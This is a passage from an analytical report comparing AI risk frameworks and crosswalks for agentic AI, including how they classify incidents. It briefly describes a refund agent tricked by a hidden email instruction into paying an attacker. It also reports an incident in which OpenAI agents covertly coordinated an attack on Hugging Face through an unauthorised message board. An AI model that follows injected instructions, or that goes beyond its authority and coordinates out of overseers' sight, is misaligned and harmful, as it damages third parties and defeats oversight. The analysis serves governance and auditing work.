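Galdon Clavell and colleagues single out bias, privacy and security as having close matches in ten or more frameworks. Transparency also reaches that threshold, with close matches in one more framework than security.

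The five frameworks with a close match for agentic AI are AIUC-1, OWASP's Top 10, IBM's AI Risk Atlas, AIR 2024 and the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile, which extends NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to agents. The EU AI Act has a weaker match, and ISO/IEC 42001 has none.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues call this a governance gap and attribute it to laws and standards taking years to negotiate, while agents came into wide use within about eighteen months. They suggest that regulators could amend existing rules, issue guidance on interpreting them, or write new ones for agents. Until then, they say, an auditor who assesses an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 should also use a framework written for agents.

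The MIT AI Risk Repository offers evidence of a gap that does not depend on Eticas's matches. Its chart of how well governance documents cover each risk shows multi-agent risks among the less well covered. A language model rated the documents, so the chart is only rough evidence. Governments have begun to fill the gap. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is an analytical framework written for the Australian government on agents that work across organisational boundaries. These would include a refund agent that settles claims with a courier company's agent.

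However, a weak match in a crosswalk does not mean a weak legal duty, as the EU AI Act's requirements for the hiring agent show. Galdon Clavell and colleagues cite *AI Agents Under EU Law* as confirming the gap, but that paper argues that the Act does cover agents, although it finds difficulties with compliance. The crosswalk shows only that the Act has little vocabulary for agent risks, not that it lacks rules for them.

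### Checking the matches

Eticas made the matches itself, and because it sells audits, it benefits if buyers conclude that existing frameworks are not enough. Outsiders can check only part of its work. As of May 2026, Eticas had not published its subcategory matches or the citations behind its matches. It has since published some subcategories, but not the full citations.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that only AIUC-1, the Agentic Profile, OWASP's Top 10 and IBM's atlas cover agents directly, and that all four date from 2025 or later. But their table also gives a close match to AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. Its creators also turned it into AIR-Bench, a safety test for models. If the table is right, some regulator or company had written about a similar risk by 2024, and the gap is a little smaller than Galdon Clavell and colleagues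 claim.

The table's blank for MIT under agentic AI is also doubtful. MIT's repository has an entry called "Multi-agent risks", and one of Eticas's two sub-groups for agentic AI is "Multi-agent Integrity", which covers failures that spread between agents and conflicts between their goals. Even if the definitions differ too much for a close match, the two entries are surely related. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents its database as a foundation for more coordinated auditing, so omitting a match to it matters more than omitting a match to a specialised standard.

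Comparing the July table with the May file reveals further differences.

| Eticas category | Outside framework | May file | July table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI | AIR 2024 | None | Close |
| Agentic AI | AIUC-1 | None | Close |
| Governance | MIT ("Governance failure") | Close | None |
| Security and misuse | W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary | Close | None |
| Environmental impact | China's TC260 framework | Close | None |

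The added matches could come from subcategories, which the May file left out. The lost matches are harder to explain. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that they matched TC260 to four of their categories, but the table shows only three, so the environmental match is probably missing by mistake. The other two lost matches may be missing because the May file made them at higher levels and the table is supposed to count only subcategories. But that explanation may not hold, because the table also includes four standards from the engineering body IEEE that Eticas matched only to whole categories.

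These errors do not change the main result. Adding a close match to MIT would give agentic AI six close matches instead of five, still about half as many as bias or privacy. But the errors make individual cells unreliable, so a vendor should not treat a blank cell as evidence that a framework ignores a risk.

### The check against NIST AI 600-1

A crosswalk that starts from Eticas's categories cannot reveal a risk that Eticas has left out, because that risk has no row. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore also worked in the other direction, starting from NIST AI 600-1, a 2024 NIST publication on generative AI. It lists twelve risk areas:

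- information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation (confident false statements)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human–AI configuration, which includes people relying too heavily on AI
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
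- value chain and component integration.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that their taxonomy covers seven areas directly and four partly. It omits the remaining area, intellectual property. It does include leaks of confidential or proprietary information, but the authors consider copyright and patents outside what an audit of a system can measure.

Using an outside list was sensible because Eticas could not shape it to fit its own categories. But Eticas still decided what counted as direct or partial coverage, and a broad category can appear to cover a lot. In the May file, for example, one match connects Eticas's sub-group on harmful misuse to three NIST areas: weapons information, dangerous content and obscene content. An auditor could test that sub-group by trying to make an agent insult customers, without checking whether it would provide weapons information.

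The check is also a weak test of agent coverage, because none of the twelve areas deals specifically with systems that take actions through tools. Eticas could cover all twelve and still miss an important agent risk. OWASP's Top 10 would be a better list for this. In the May file, Eticas matched its agentic category to only the first three of the ten entries, with a note that the category did not yet include memory poisoning. By July, Eticas had placed memory poisoning under security, so an auditor who selected only the agentic category for the refund agent could overlook false notes in its memory.

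### OWASP's mappings between its own lists

In the AIVSS manual, OWASP maps its Top 10 to the ten core risks that AIVSS scores. The mapping loses information, even though OWASP maintains both lists.

| Top 10 entry | Primary match in AIVSS |
|---|---|
| Tool Misuse & Exploitation | Tool misuse |
| Unexpected Code Execution | Tool misuse |
| Identity & Privilege Abuse | Access control violation |
| Rogue Agents | Access control violation |
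| Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | Identity impersonation |

Someone who sees only "tool misuse" cannot tell whether the original finding was a bad refund or an agent that ran hostile code. The last match in the table is also questionable, because an agent can persuade a supervisor to approve a false refund without pretending to be anyone else.

Two AIVSS risks, untraceability and insecure interaction with critical systems, are not the primary match for any Top 10 entry. OWASP's contributors ranked insecure interaction with critical systems among the three most severe risks, but a team that converted its Top 10 findings to AIVSS using only primary matches would never record a finding under it. OWASP does not claim a strict one-to-one correspondence, and its overlapping matches include both risks.

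Chaining matches through the manual's second mapping, from MAESTRO's layers to the AIVSS risks, can send a team to the wrong layer. OWASP matches unexpected code execution to tool misuse, which it associates mainly with MAESTRO's layer of outside tools and services. A team that followed this chain would start there, but the hostile code may run on the shop's own server, which belongs to the deployment layer. OWASP's overlapping match for code execution, access control violation, would lead the team to the deployment layer.

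OWASP has also published a two-way crosswalk between the Top 10 and AIUC-1. Its May 2026 summary lists eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity, containment of running agents and proof of where components come from. Eticas's table rates AIUC-1 as a close match on agents. Both findings can be right, because one closely matching subcategory is enough for that rating, while OWASP looked for gaps across ten risks. AIUC released a new version of its standard in July, which may have closed some of these gaps.

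### Two cases under five frameworks

Classifying two cases shows how the categories work in practice. In the first, a hidden instruction in an email makes the refund agent pay an attacker $190. The second is the July 2026 incident at the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the platform over several days, with no outside attacker directing them.

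The table gives the closest labels, though another rater could reasonably choose differently.

| Framework | Hidden instruction to the refund agent | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Agent Goal Hijack; Tool Misuse & Exploitation | Rogue Agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection; use of the agent's tools; financial harm | None for agents that start an attack themselves; labels for single steps if the agents count as the attacker |
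| Microsoft's failure modes | Cross-domain prompt injection; agent compromise | Excessive agency; insufficient isolation |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Privacy and security; malicious actors | AI system safety, failures and limitations, including multi-agent risks |
| AIUC-1 | Outside tests of resistance to attack; restrictions on tool calls | Restrictions on tool calls; no clear match for the coordination |

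The five frameworks largely agree about the refund agent. Each covers attacks through text that the agent reads, though the names differ. Microsoft's "cross-domain" prompt injection and ATLAS's "indirect" prompt injection both mean that the instruction arrives in outside material rather than from the user.

Most of the extra labels apply to different parts of the same event. Goal hijack refers to the change in the agent's goal, tool misuse to the payment, and financial harm to the shop's loss. Merging incident reports from all five frameworks would produce eleven labels for this one payment. A database should therefore give the incident a single identifier and attach the labels to it.

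The frameworks agree less about the Hugging Face incident, mainly because some of their categories assume an attacker who manipulates the agent. OWASP's entry on insecure communication between agents does not fit because it covers attackers who tamper with the messages. Microsoft's agent compromise category does not fit either, because nobody had taken control of the agents. "Rogue Agents" is the clearest label, but OWASP maps it to an access control violation. That mapping describes how the agents could get into systems they should not have entered, but not that they departed from their assigned purpose.

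The right label also depends on who is classifying the incident. For Hugging Face, this was an attack by outsiders, and its security team could use ATLAS and MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary attacks to work out how they got in. OpenAI had to explain why its own agents had attacked anyone, and a list of attackers' techniques does not help with that. MIT's causal questions separate the two problems better because one of them is whether a human or an AI caused the harm. Another is whether the harm was intentional, which is much harder to answer for a group of agents.

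AIUC-1 labels safeguards, not incidents. An investigator could use it to ask whether the agents' tools had proper limits, but the label "restrictions on tool calls" would describe what happened poorly. OWASP's gap analysis had already identified the containment of running agents as an area where AIUC-1 might need more.

### Risks that recur and risks that appear in few lists

Attacks on agents are the most widely shared concern. All five frameworks in the two-case table cover hidden instructions, as do NIST's information security area and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Leaks of personal data also recur, although OWASP's Top 10 treats them as a result of other failures rather than giving them their own entry.

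Other risks appear less consistently.

| Risk | Where it appears | Where it is missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order | Eticas, MIT, AIUC-1 | OWASP's Top 10, ATLAS |
| People trusting an agent too much | OWASP, MIT, NIST AI 600-1 | Eticas's public categories |
| Failures that involve several agents | OWASP, Microsoft, MIT, Eticas | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST AI 600-1 |
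| Environmental harm | MIT, IBM, NIST AI 600-1, Eticas | OWASP's Top 10, ATLAS, AIUC-1 |
| Copyright and patents | NIST AI 600-1 | Eticas |

Some of these omissions are deliberate. ATLAS has no reason to list electricity use, and Eticas puts overreliance in a category it has not yet published. The omission of ordinary mistakes matters more for the shop, and OWASP's Top 10 and ATLAS don't cover them even when used together.

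Counting how many lists include a risk also understates the importance of recent risks, because fewer lists have had time to add them. Multi-agent failures would have looked minor by that measure in early 2026, a few months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The same label with different tests, thresholds and duties

Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that audits by two firms remain comparable "at the conceptual level" if both use Eticas's identifiers, even if their tests differ. This is true only in the sense that both audits concern the same risk. In the paper's leak example, the disclosure rate ranged from 0% to 84% depending on the prompt, so two auditors could have used the same identifier and reported opposite conclusions about the same model. Thresholds also differ, since Eticas grades leak rates by severity while AIUC-1 sets no maximum rate.

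The frameworks also impose different duties. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map leaks of personal data to seven frameworks and write that one mapped risk "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". The table shows what each of the seven requires of the refund agent's vendor.

| Framework | Eticas's match | Requirement for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, AIR 2024 and IBM's Risk Atlas | Exact | None, because they are catalogues |
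| AIUC-1 | Exact | Safeguards, if the vendor wants a certificate |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Close | None, because its actions are suggestions |
| W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary | Close | None, because it only defines terms |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Narrower | None, because the agent is not high-risk |

None of the seven imposes a legal duty on the vendor to prevent leaks from this agent, and the four exact matches are all with voluntary frameworks. In the EU, the GDPR is the law that most directly protects the customer's address, but it is not among the 18 frameworks. Eticas's crosswalk links to it only through the W3C vocabulary's terms for data-protection law.
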